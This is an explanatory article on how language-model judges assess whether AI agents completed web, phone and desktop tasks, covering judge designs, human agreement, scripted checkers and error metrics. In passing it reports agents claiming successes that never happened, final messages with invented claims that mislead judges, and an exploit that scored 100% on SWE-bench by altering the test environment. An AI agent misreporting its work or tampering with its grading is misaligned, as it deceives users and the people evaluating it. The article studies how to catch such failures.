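# How accurately language models judge whether an agent completed its task

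## How a language model judges an agent's run

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling in a web browser, operating a phone or desktop computer, or playing a game. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, such as finding a price or changing an account setting, and the agent takes one action after another until it stops or reaches its step limit. The agent may stop early, go off course, or report a success that never happened, so something has to check the run. Since early 2024, researchers have increasingly used language models to do this. A judge here is a language model together with its prompt (the written instructions it works from) and the procedure that selects the evidence it sees. The underlying language model is called the judge model, and one judge design can be used with many different judge models.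 Papers also use "verifier", "evaluator" and "reward model" to mean much the same thing as "judge".

The judge works from the trajectory, which is the record of one run. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, write it as a sequence:

$$\{o_1, (r_1, a_1), o_2, (r_2, a_2), \ldots, o_n\}$$

Each *o* is an observation of the browser, each *a* an action, and each *r* the agent's written reasoning for that action. An observation here includes a screenshot, the page's structure in code, and an accessibility tree, which is a structured text description of the page's elements. Real trajectories often lack some of these parts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that OpenAI's browser agent Operator does not expose its intermediate reasoning and that the research agent SeeAct returns no final message to the user.

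*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a goal and a trajectory and returns a response, which in the simplest case is 1 for success or 0 for failure. A procedure must first convert the trajectory into text and images that fit the judge model's input. Judge designs differ mostly in this procedure, which can be as simple as listing the actions or can use a second language model to summarize the observations.

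### One purchase, from instruction to verdict

The VisualWebArena benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, includes a mock online shop. One task is to buy the cheapest cereal in the Cereals category that has a graphic character on the box. The agent must buy a product that is in the right category, has a character on the box, and costs the least among the products that meet both requirements.

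In a run that Lù and colleagues describe, the agent found the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs. It put the box in the cart, told the user it had found the cheapest cereal, and stopped. The complete trajectory consisted of the pages the agent had seen, its actions, its reasoning at each step and its closing message.

The trajectory then went to a judge running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Lù and colleagues' prompt for their judges contains the user's goal, the page address, action and agent's reasoning for every step, and the final state of the page as an accessibility tree or screenshot. The judge answers four questions: whether the actions achieved the goal, whether any unnecessary action could have had side effects, how efficient the run was, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. It writes out its reasoning and puts each answer between fixed tags so that a program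 can extract it.

The judge's verdict was success. Its reasoning stated that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal, although the agent had bought nothing.

### Why not a script or a person

The older way to grade such a run is with a scripted checker, which is code written for a single task. It tests the answer, the address of the last page, a file or a database record. WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, has 812 tasks, each with its own handwritten test (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*). A test may, for instance, compare one element of a page with a reference value. Whoever writes the checker for the cereal task has to work out beforehand which box is right and where the shop records an order, and none of that work carries over to the next task.

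Scripts can also reject correct answers because of their wording. Lù and colleagues describe a WebArena task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. Its checker accepts only "Acadia National Park", so it rejects an agent that names the park in a full sentence. Tasks on live websites also become outdated. Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier collection, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Many other tasks have no fixed answer to test against. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, assembled 643 tasks on 15 popular websites but could attach a stable, complete answer to only 22.3%. The others asked for summaries, had too many correct answers to list, or concerned things that change from day to day, such as flight prices.

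People can handle all of this, but slowly. He and colleagues gave human evaluators every screenshot and action from a run and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. For 300 of the tasks, three people judged each run. Xue and colleagues ran six agents on a benchmark of 300 tasks, with at least two people labelling each run and a third settling conflicts. Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. Lù and colleagues had six annotators with research experience in web agents label 1,302 trajectories. Every new agent or version produces new runs that people have to review. A language model judge needs only some model calls, and it can grade tasks for which nobody has written a test.

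### What people do with the verdict

The simplest use of a judge is to score a benchmark. The agent attempts every task, the judge accepts or rejects each run, and the share of accepted runs is the agent's success rate. He et al. built their judge for this purpose.

Researchers also use a judge's verdicts to select training examples. Pan and colleagues collected 737 trajectories from an agent attempting 80 iPhone tasks, had a judge rate each step, and trained the agent only on the steps rated as progress or as reaching the goal. In *NNetNav*, Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a judge to filter a synthetic dataset of more than 10,000 demonstrations, with no human labels.

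The model's verdict can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. An accepted run earns a reward of 1 and a rejected run earns 0, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

A judge can also decide what an agent keeps for later, without any retraining. Pan and colleagues tested this with Reflexion, a method in which an agent tries a task and a judge rules on the attempt. If the judge rules it a failure, a language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is added to the agent's memory. The agent then tries again, for up to three rounds. If the judge rules the attempt a success, the process ends without a reflection. Voyager, a Minecraft agent unrelated to WebVoyager, adds a new program to its skill library only after a judge has accepted the run that used it.

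### Four designs

The designs below differ in which parts of the trajectory reach the judge model.

| Judge | What it sees of the pages | List of actions | Agent's final message | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, WebVoyager (January 2024) | All screenshots | No | Yes | Success or not |
| Pan and colleagues (April 2024) | Last screenshot, or a text description of it | Yes | Yes | Success or failure |
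| Murty and colleagues, NNetNav (October 2024) | A written summary of what changed after each action | Only through the summaries | No | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| Xue and colleagues, WebJudge (April 2025) | Screenshots it has rated as relevant | Yes | No | Success or failure |

The three from 2024 ran on models such as GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model that could read images. Much stronger models have since replaced those, but the three are still useful to know because researchers keep comparing later work with them.

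**The last screen and the action list.** Pan and colleagues use the simplest design, a single call to GPT-4V with the instruction, the list of actions, the final screenshot and the agent's reply. Their prompt sorts tasks by what the user wants. If the user wants information, the reply must contain it or state that it is unavailable, and the actions must have been sufficient. For example, an agent that lists a shop's top-searched items without sorting by number of searches has probably failed. If the user wants to reach a certain page or change some content, the judge should go by the actions and the final page and can disregard the reply. Buying cereal comes closest to changing content, so under these rules the judge should ignore the agent's message about Cocoa Puffs. The judge model writes its thoughts on one line and "success" or "failure" on the next.

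Pan and colleagues used only the last screen because adding earlier ones brought no improvement in preliminary experiments. They attributed this to the difficulty models of the time had with long inputs.

They also built a cheaper variant with two stages. First a captioning model turns the screenshot into a detailed text description, and then a text-only model (GPT-4 or the openly available Mixtral) judges the run from the description, the instruction and the actions. For the captioner, they trained a small open model on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions that GPT-4V had drafted and people had corrected. They withheld the user's instruction from the captioner because, when given the instruction, it tended to describe things that would have been relevant but were not on the screen. The variant's weakness is that the judge never receives details the caption leaves out.

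For the iPhone experiment, the same team used a step-by-step judge that compares the screen before and after an action and labels the result "towards the goal", "not sure", "goal reached" or "away from the goal". The judge is prompted to choose "not sure" when in doubt.

**All the screens and the final answer.** WebVoyager is the name of an agent, its benchmark and the judge that He and colleagues built for them. The judge receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots, where *k* is adjustable. In the main setting it receives every screenshot, which was feasible because the agent could take at most 15 steps. Rosset and colleagues describe a later version that, by default, keeps only the last 30 screenshots when there are too many. The judge never receives the list of actions, so it has to infer what the agent did from the screenshots.

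He et al. wrote rules for weighing the screenshots and the agent's answer. The judge must not assume anything that the screenshots do not show, and a task with two parts fails if either part is missing. If the answer contradicts a screenshot, the judge must go by the screenshot. But if the answer contains something that no screenshot mentions, the judge must believe the answer. This last rule is hard to reconcile with the first, because it allows the judge to accept a claim that no screenshot supports.

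**Summaries of changes and a rating.** Murty and colleagues had a different problem. They wanted training data for browser agents on websites where nobody had written any tasks, so they let an agent explore first and worked out afterwards what task it might have been doing. The procedure runs as follows:

1. After each action, a language model compares the accessibility trees from before and after and describes the change in a sentence or two.
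2. Every four steps, another call reads these descriptions and guesses an instruction that the run so far would satisfy.
3. A judge reads the guessed instruction and the descriptions and rates the match from 1 to 5.
4. If the rating is too low, the exploration ends there. Otherwise the run so far becomes a training example, and the agent carries on, up to 40 steps.

All of these calls go to the same model, Llama-3.1-70B in the main experiment, with different prompts. The judge sees only the summaries, not the images or pages. Its prompt reserves a 5 for runs without errors and allows a 4 for minor errors or for a task that was "more than 70% completed". The original implementation counts 4 and above as success, according to Lù and colleagues. An unfinished task can therefore pass by design. If this judge scored the cereal run against the shopper's instruction, a 4 would be easy to defend,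 since only the checkout was missing. That may be acceptable for gathering varied training data, but it is a different standard from whether the user got the cereal.

**Key points first, then selected screens.** Xue and colleagues introduced WebJudge in 2025 in response to the first two designs. They argue that a judge that sees only the last screenshot misses crucial intermediate steps, while one that sees every screenshot can get more input than it can handle. WebJudge works in three steps.

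First, the judge model reads only the task description and extracts its key points, without adding anything that the description does not state. If the task includes a word such as "cheapest" or "newest", the key point must be that the agent used the site's own sorting or filtering function. Second, the judge model describes each screenshot separately and scores it from 1 to 5 on how much of the evidence needed to judge the task it shows. It keeps screenshots that score 3 or more. Third, in a final call, the judge model receives the task, the key points, the list of actions, and the kept screenshots with the reasons for keeping them, and returns success or failure.

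The rules for that last call are strict. If the user asked for prices from $25 to $200 and the agent set the filter to $0 to $200, the run fails. Some tasks also require a submission before they count as done, and the cereal run should fail under this rule. An agent that picked out the cheapest box by eye instead of sorting the list could fail too, though the prompt makes an exception when the page already shows every available item. Xue and colleagues wrote these rules for their benchmark, whose tasks rely heavily on filters, and they provide a more general prompt for use elsewhere. That prompt drops the exception and fails an agent that gets stuck in a loop.

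WebJudge also leaves out the agent's final message. Some agents do not produce one, and Xue and colleagues found that the messages often contained invented claims that misled the judge. As a result, when an agent's whole task is to report a fact, WebJudge evaluates only what appeared on the agent's screen, not what it told the user.

Scoring every screenshot separately makes long runs expensive to judge, because the number of model calls grows with the length of the run. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to score the screenshots, which leaves two calls to a large model per run, one for the key points and one for the verdict. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, selects screenshots separately for each requirement of the task.

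## What counts as completing the task, and who decides

Lù and colleagues counted the cereal run as a failure because the user had asked the agent to buy the box. Annotators following different rules could label a very similar run a success, and a judge that accepted it would then be right. A judge's error rate therefore depends on how success is defined and who applies the definition.

### Outcome and process

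Rosset and colleagues give every run two labels. The outcome label answers yes or no to one question: would a reasonable user, looking at the end state, consider the task done? The process label measures how well the agent acted, leaving out obstacles it could not control. It comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model writes from the task alone before scoring begins. Each criterion carries a number of points, and the process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

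$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned points}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i}$$

Here *A* is the set of criteria that apply to the run. A score of 0.8 or more counts as a process success.

One task asked how much it costs to select a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for the seat price. Its total was 10 of 13, or 0.77, just short of the threshold. If there had been no direct flights, the seat-price criterion would not have counted toward the points earned or the points possible, and the agent would have scored 9 of 9 for the same search.

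The agent loses no process points for running into login walls, CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated visitors), sold-out products or closed businesses. It does lose points for choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact, ignoring an available filter or giving up after one failed attempt. The table shows both labels for some awkward cases.

| What happened | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
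| A login wall stopped the agent, which reported the problem | Failure | Success |
| The agent stopped at the point of payment, without permission to pay | Success | Success |
| The agent stopped at the point of payment, with permission to pay | Failure | Failure |
| The named site was blocked, so the agent got the right result from another | Success | Success |
| The agent bought something extra that nobody had requested | Failure | Points lost according to how serious it was |

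The login wall shows why Rosset and colleagues wanted separate labels for outcome and process. The user got nothing, so the outcome is a failure, but the agent did everything it could. Training on outcomes alone would penalise the agent for the website's behaviour, while training on process alone would reward runs that produce nothing for the user.

An item left in the cart is harder to classify. Rosset and colleagues call the boundary of a transaction, such as a checkout page, a "critical point", which an agent should not cross without permission. The word "buy" does not always give that permission. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and "then buy it on Amazon", but under the rubric the agent should proceed to the critical point and no further. An agent that stopped at that checkout could pass without buying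 anything. The cereal agent stopped earlier, at the cart, but it was in a mock shop where a purchase would have cost no money, and Lù and colleagues' experts required the purchase.

Rosset and colleagues judge a booking on the wrong site by the user's primary intent. They reason that someone who asks for a table through the booking service Resy mostly wants a table, and would accept one booked through OpenTable unless they had said otherwise. This is debatable, since naming Resy could itself be a way of ruling out other services. Rosset and colleagues also list never trying the named platform and switching sources without telling the user as agent errors, so how the agent came to use OpenTable still matters.

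The two teams also treat unrequested extras differently. Rosset and colleagues assume that users will accept a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 but not an unrequested warranty, so buying one makes the outcome a failure. Lù and colleagues ask about side effects in a separate question, so an agent that buys the right product and several irrelevant ones is marked as having caused side effects whether or not the task counts as a success. The same verdict from a judge could therefore be correct under one scheme and wrong under the other.

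### How far people agree

Even with one set of rules, annotators disagree about some runs. Lù and colleagues had a second person label the runs of one agent, GPT-4o on WebArena, and the two sets of success labels matched 89.3% of the time. That figure doesn't cover the other three agents or the other four benchmarks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label MobileJudgeBench, a collection of 931 runs on emulated Android phones. Two to four students labeled each run, and pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average. Both teams settled disagreements by discussion, so their final labels should be somewhat better than these percentages indicate.

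Percentages like these are hard to compare, because two people can agree often by luck. If each of two annotators accepted a random 10% of runs, they would still agree on 82%, almost always that a run had failed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

The observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is the share of runs on which the two verdicts match. The two annotators accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the runs, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two annotators who match on 80% of runs have a kappa of 0.60 if each accepts half the runs, but only about 0.38 if each accepts a fifth.

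Neither agreement figure, 89.3% or 88.4%, comes with a kappa, but kappa can be estimated roughly from the share of successful runs. In the final labels, 52.8% of the phone runs and about 42% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs are successes. If the annotators accepted runs at about those rates, kappa is a little under 0.8 for both.

Agreement was clearly lower in the labels that Rosset and colleagues commissioned through the company Browserbase for CUAVerifierBench, their test set for judges. Outside annotators labelled runs by Fara-7B, a small browser agent, on live websites. On the 103 tasks with two annotators, the outcome labels matched 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. After the annotators had read a judge's verdict and reasoning, agreement rose to 82.5% but kappa fell to 0.53. Kappa fell because the annotators now rejected more runs, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about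 53% to about 63%.

The gap between 0.57 and nearly 0.8 could have several causes. The Browserbase annotators had ten practice runs, whereas Lù and colleagues' six annotators do research on web agents. The tasks and agents also differed, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

Whether an agent made a reasonable effort is more a matter of opinion than whether the user got the booking, and people agreed less about process than about outcome. The Browserbase annotators' yes-or-no process verdicts matched 72.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45. Kappa was only 0.36 when their rubric scores were converted to verdicts at the 0.8 threshold.

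### Verdicts that changed on a second look

The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice. They first judged it from the task, the unscored rubric and the trajectory. They then read the verdict and scores from Rosset and colleagues' own judge, the Universal Verifier running on GPT-5.2, and could agree or disagree. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%). They changed 31 from success to failure and two to success, in each case agreeing with the judge. The remaining change went against the judge.

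Some of these changes corrected first verdicts that were wrong, as anyone can check against the record. One annotator described a run where the agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the right filters, and the annotator trusted the result until the judge pointed out a cheaper car still visible in the list. In another run, the agent found the names of a set of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave them to the user. In a third, the annotator had accepted that a UPS location offered services that sounded normal for UPS, though no screenshot showed them.

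That does not rule out anchoring, in which people drift towards an opinion because they have just read it. The direction of the changes is weak evidence either way, because the judge was much stricter than the annotators. It had rejected 62% of the runs they first accepted, so most disagreements could only move them from success to failure. The annotators still disagreed with the judge in many cases after reading its reasoning, and it had rejected 35% of the runs they then accepted. A better test would give some annotators a second look without the judge's reasoning, and show others a persuasive argument for a wrong verdict.

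The choice of labels affects a judge's measured accuracy. The Universal Verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.39 before they read its reasoning and 0.63 afterwards. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, comparing its kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs, with the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57. But the 0.58 is based on the later labels. Against the labels that people gave independently, the judge fell well short of the 0.57 they reached with one another. The later labels are probably more accurate, but they aren't independent evidence of the judge's accuracy because its reasoning helped to produce them.

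Rosset and colleagues also rechecked a sample of 30 AgentRewardBench runs that had ended within the step limit and that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful. One expert reviewed them under Rosset and colleagues' outcome guidelines and judged 8 to be failures. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of about 0.27, but it is the share of accepted runs that failed, while a false positive rate normally means the share of failed runs that were accepted. With only 30 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, and the estimate depends on one expert's judgment.

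Stricter guidelines may account for some of the eight, but the example Rosset and colleagues give looks like a simple oversight. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a listing for a spring mattress whose picture was a phone screenshot. A judge that correctly rejected that run would have been marked wrong on AgentRewardBench, one of the main collections for measuring judges.

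### Scripted checkers as the standard

Some studies avoid human labels and score judges against the scripts that come with a benchmark. Scripts give the same verdict every time, but like human labels, they can be wrong. Lù and colleagues compared the scripts of five benchmarks with their experts' labels. The experts considered 83.8% of the runs that the scripts accepted successful (the scripts' precision). The scripts accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful (their recall). For example, one WebArena script rejects a correct answer that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence.

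The scripts were far better on some benchmarks than on others. On WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, precision was 100% and recall 91.9%. On WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer ones, recall fell to 38.5%. WebArena's scripts had a precision of 79.0% and a recall of 53.8%.

Errors this large can change which agent appears better. On WebArena, the experts judged that GPT-4o completed 42.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, completed 33.3%. Scored by the scripts, GPT-4o had a success rate of 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL had 29.5%, which reversed their ranking.

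In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined the scripts' rejections directly. They took 150 public runs that a benchmark had recorded as failures and asked whether each verdict was right. Of these, 93 came from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. Reviewers sorted each run into one of four groups:

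- a genuine failure by the agent;
- correct work that the checker had rejected;
- a broken task, which nobody could have completed as set up;
- a case that the surviving evidence could not settle.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, first labelled all 150 runs separately. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 runs where the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 where they had agreed. When the two groups agreed, their label stood. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. The other 46 labels came from the two models alone.

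| Benchmark | What the checker tests | Recorded failures | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, page address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
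| AssistantBench | Answer to an open-web question, against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. The samples for individual benchmarks are small, and Dong and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the run as a failure. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next.

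Whether all of these verdicts are wrong depends on whether the label judges outcome or process. The agent that met the CAPTCHA never found the user a place to eat, so the outcome was a failure by Rosset and colleagues' definition. Blaming the agent for that failure is an error in judging process. If only outcomes matter, the clear errors are the 16 runs (10.7%) in which the checker rejected correct work.

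That figure is compatible with a recall of 55.9% because the two use different denominators. Recall is measured over successful runs, while the audit's figure is measured over recorded failures, most of which are genuine because the agents failed most tasks. Lù and colleagues' figures imply that experts judged about 14% of all the runs their scripts rejected to be successes, and about 24% of those on WebArena. The audit found 21.7% on WebArena. The two sets of runs overlap, but different people read them, so the similar results offer some reassurance.

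Even so, the audit's total depends on who labelled the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the Claude model marked 7.7% of verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 marked 13.5%, and the two groups of people marked 13.5% and 20.2%. The two groups agreed on 85.6% of these runs, with a kappa of 0.59. Dong and colleagues had deliberately filled this set with difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary runs would probably be higher.

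### Failed work that a script accepts

Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit could not detect false positives, which are failed runs that a checker accepts. Lù and colleagues' precision figure gives some idea of how common these are. Experts judged that about one in six of the runs the scripts accepted had failed.

SWE-bench is a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software and their repairs are graded by tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid repair. The benchmark's curators discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew a cleaned set of 500 from those that remained. Even so, the tests for 26 tasks in the cleaned set were still letting incorrect repairs pass a year later. Separately, an exploit scored 100% on the cleaned set without solving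 any task, because the agent's code could alter the environment in which the tests ran.

Zhang and colleagues needed trustworthy verdicts for their own experiments, so they tested the official scripts on attempts whose correctness they already knew. On τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests such as refunds, they used an agent's full run, the same run without its last change to the database, and a run in which nothing happened. The shortened run is close to the cereal case, since only the decisive step is missing. If a script accepted an incorrect attempt, they treated this as a defect in the script and did not use the verdict as a label. They repeated each check three times and settled by hand any verdict that contradicted the intended one. Testing scripts this way catches false positives that an audit of recorded failures would miss, but only for the kinds of mistake that someone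 thought to build.

Scripts work best when the task leaves one recognizable trace, such as a record in ServiceNow. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, Wang and colleagues put the accuracy of scripts that read the device's state at 94.6% against human labels. OSWorld's checkers also read the state directly, but they rejected eight correct solutions that reached the goal in a way the checkers' designers had not foreseen.

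### What these labels can establish about a judge

A judge that agreed with Lù and colleagues' experts on every run would have a precision of only 55.9% when scored against the benchmarks' scripts, because the scripts accept only that share of the runs the experts judged successful. Almost half of its acceptances would be counted as mistakes. A low score against scripts is therefore weak evidence that a judge is too lenient, unless someone has read the disputed runs. Pan and colleagues scored their WebArena judges against the benchmark's scripts.

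Human labels also set a limit, though a milder one. Suppose every run has a right answer and two annotators make mistakes equally often and independently. The Browserbase agreement of 79.6% would then mean that each is wrong on about 12% of runs, and a perfect judge would match either of them only about 88% of the time. Majority votes and discussion raise that figure. Labels of this quality are good enough to identify a judge that accepts half of all failed runs, but not to determine which of two judges is better when their scores differ by a point or two.

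The assumption that annotators make independent mistakes is probably too optimistic, because they tend to miss the same things, such as a cheaper car further down the list or an answer that the agent found but never passed on. Discussion does not help when none of them has noticed the problem. A judge that also misses it is marked correct, while a judge that catches it is marked as giving a false negative. Human labels are therefore least reliable for runs that look finished but are not, and a low false positive rate measured against them may partly reflect failures that the annotators also missed.

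## How judge errors are counted

A judge's error rates are calculated by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are treated as correct even where they are wrong. Each run is labelled a success or a failure, and the judge either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible combinations. The table below counts them for a judge that accepts 90% of successful runs and 45% of failed ones, when the agent succeeds on 47% of its tasks. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured these rates on VisualWebArena for a judge using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning. The total of 2,000 runs is invented so that the counts are whole numbers.

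| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 846 true positives (TP) | 94 false negatives (FN) | 940 |
| Run failed | 477 false positives (FP) | 583 true negatives (TN) | 1,060 |
| Total | 1,323 | 677 | 2,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, also called sensitivity or true positive rate | Share of successful runs that the judge accepts | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
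| False negative rate | Share of successful runs that the judge rejects | FN / (TP + FN) | 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of failed runs that the judge accepts | FP / (FP + TN) | 45% |
| True negative rate, also called specificity | Share of failed runs that the judge rejects | TN / (FP + TN) | 55% |
| Precision | Share of accepted runs that really succeeded | TP / (TP + FP) | 64% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | (TP + TN) / all runs | 71% |
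| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and true negative rate | (recall + true negative rate) / 2 | 72.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 75% |

The false negative rate is 1 minus recall, and the true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate. A judge's recall, its false positive rate and the agent's success rate are enough to calculate everything else in the table.

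### Precision depends on the agent

The first four measures each look only at successful runs or only at failed runs, so changing the mix of the two leaves them alone. Precision combines both groups. Write *s* for the agent's true success rate, *R* for the judge's recall and *F* for its false positive rate. The judge correctly accepts a share *Rs* of all runs and wrongly accepts a share *F*(1 − *s*), which gives

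$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rs}{Rs + F(1-s)}$$

An agent that fails more often gives the judge more failures to accept by mistake and fewer successes to accept correctly. Here is the same judge with three agents, again with 2,000 runs each:

| True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Judged success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 846 of 940 | 477 of 1,060 | 66.2% | 0.64 |
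| 22% | 396 of 440 | 702 of 1,560 | 54.9% | 0.36 |
| 5% | 90 of 100 | 855 of 1,900 | 47.3% | 0.10 |

The judge is no worse in the bottom row than in the top row, but nine in ten of the runs it accepts in the bottom row failed.

A judge's precision depends partly on how often the agents succeed, and published measurements show this effect. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports results for a judge built on a vision-language model, which reads both images and text. The judge's false positive rate was 27.9% on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, but its precision was 68.2% on OSWorld and only 42.9% on ScienceBoard. Recall was also lower on ScienceBoard, at 60% against 75%, but that explains little of the gap in precision. The published figures imply that the agents succeeded on about 44% of the OSWorld runs and 24% of the ScienceBoard runs. If the ScienceBoard success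 rate had also been 44%, the judge's precision there would have been about 66%.

### What "no judge above 70% precision" means

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges against their experts' labels and found that none reached 70% precision. They explain this as meaning that 30% of runs are wrongly marked as successful. That 30% is a share of the runs the judge accepted, not of all runs or of all failed runs.

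To get from precision to the false positive rate, rearrange the precision formula, with *P* for precision:

$$F = R \cdot \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The most precise of the 12 judges, which ran on GPT-4o and read the final page as an accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The experts' success rates for the four agents imply about 295 successes (26.7%) and 811 failures in the 1,106 test runs. The judge therefore accepted roughly 351 runs, of which about 106 were failures. Those 106 wrong acceptances are 30% of the accepted runs but only about 13% of the failed runs, which is the false positive rate.

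The GPT-4o judge therefore looks much stricter than the Gemini judge, which had a false positive rate of 45%, but the two judged different runs. Andrade and colleagues point out that some failures in Lù and colleagues' collection are easy to spot, such as agents stuck in loops or on "page not found" errors. A false positive rate depends on how convincing the failures are, although it doesn't depend on how many there are.

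### How accuracy can mislead

Accuracy is an average of recall and the true negative rate, weighted by how common successes and failures are:

$$\text{accuracy} = sR + (1-s)(1-F)$$

When an agent fails most of the time, a judge can reach high accuracy by rejecting nearly every run. On OSWorld, Andrade and colleagues used an agent that succeeded on 22% of tasks. A judge running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to reason step by step, had a recall of 97% and an accuracy of 71%, but it accepted 37% of the failed runs. (Andrade and colleagues write that judges with similar figures accept around half of failed runs, but their results for this judge give 37%.) A program that always answered "failed" would have had an accuracy of 78%.

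Balanced accuracy ranks these two more sensibly, at 80% for the judge and 50% for the program. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing between judges. In one of the paper's examples, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contain one. The first judge finds 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses. The second finds only 57% but wrongly flags 8%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because harmless responses are so common, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

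F1 ignores true negatives. If an agent succeeded in 47% of its runs, a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of 64% without detecting a single failure. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, also shifts with the agent's success rate. Balanced accuracy doesn't, but it hides whether a judge tends to accept failures or reject successes. A judge with 97% recall and a 63% true negative rate scores 80%, the same as one with 63% recall and a 97% true negative rate. Recall and the false positive rate are more informative when reported together, along with the agent's success rate.

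### Recovering the true success rate

The judged success rate, *q*, is the share of all runs that the judge accepts. It has two parts, correct acceptances and wrong ones:

$$q = Rs + F(1-s) = F + (R-F)s$$

Solving for *s* gives the true success rate:

$$s = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

For the agent with a judged rate of 54.9%, the formula gives (54.9 − 45) / (90 − 45) = 9.9 / 45, or 22%, which is the agent's true success rate. Rogan and Gladen derived the formula for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for language model judges, with recall and the false positive rate estimated from runs that people have labelled.

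Lee and colleagues also work out when a judge flatters an agent. False positives push the judged rate up and false negatives push it down, and the two cancel when the true success rate equals

$$\frac{F}{F + (1-R)}$$

For the judge in the example, this is 45 / 55, or about 82%. The judge overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below 82% and understates it for any agent above.

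The quantity *R* − *F*, known as Youden's J, also determines how well a judge separates two agents. Collot and colleagues show that when a judge has the same error rates for both agents, the difference between their judged success rates is the true difference multiplied by *R* − *F*. The agents with true success rates of 47% and 22% are 25 points apart, but their judged rates are only 11 points apart because *R* − *F* is 0.45.

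### When the correction fails

If *R* equals *F*, the judge accepts good and bad runs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If *R* is only slightly larger, the formula works but magnifies errors in its inputs. Even when *R* − *F* is 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the judged rate becomes an error of 2.2 points in the corrected rate.

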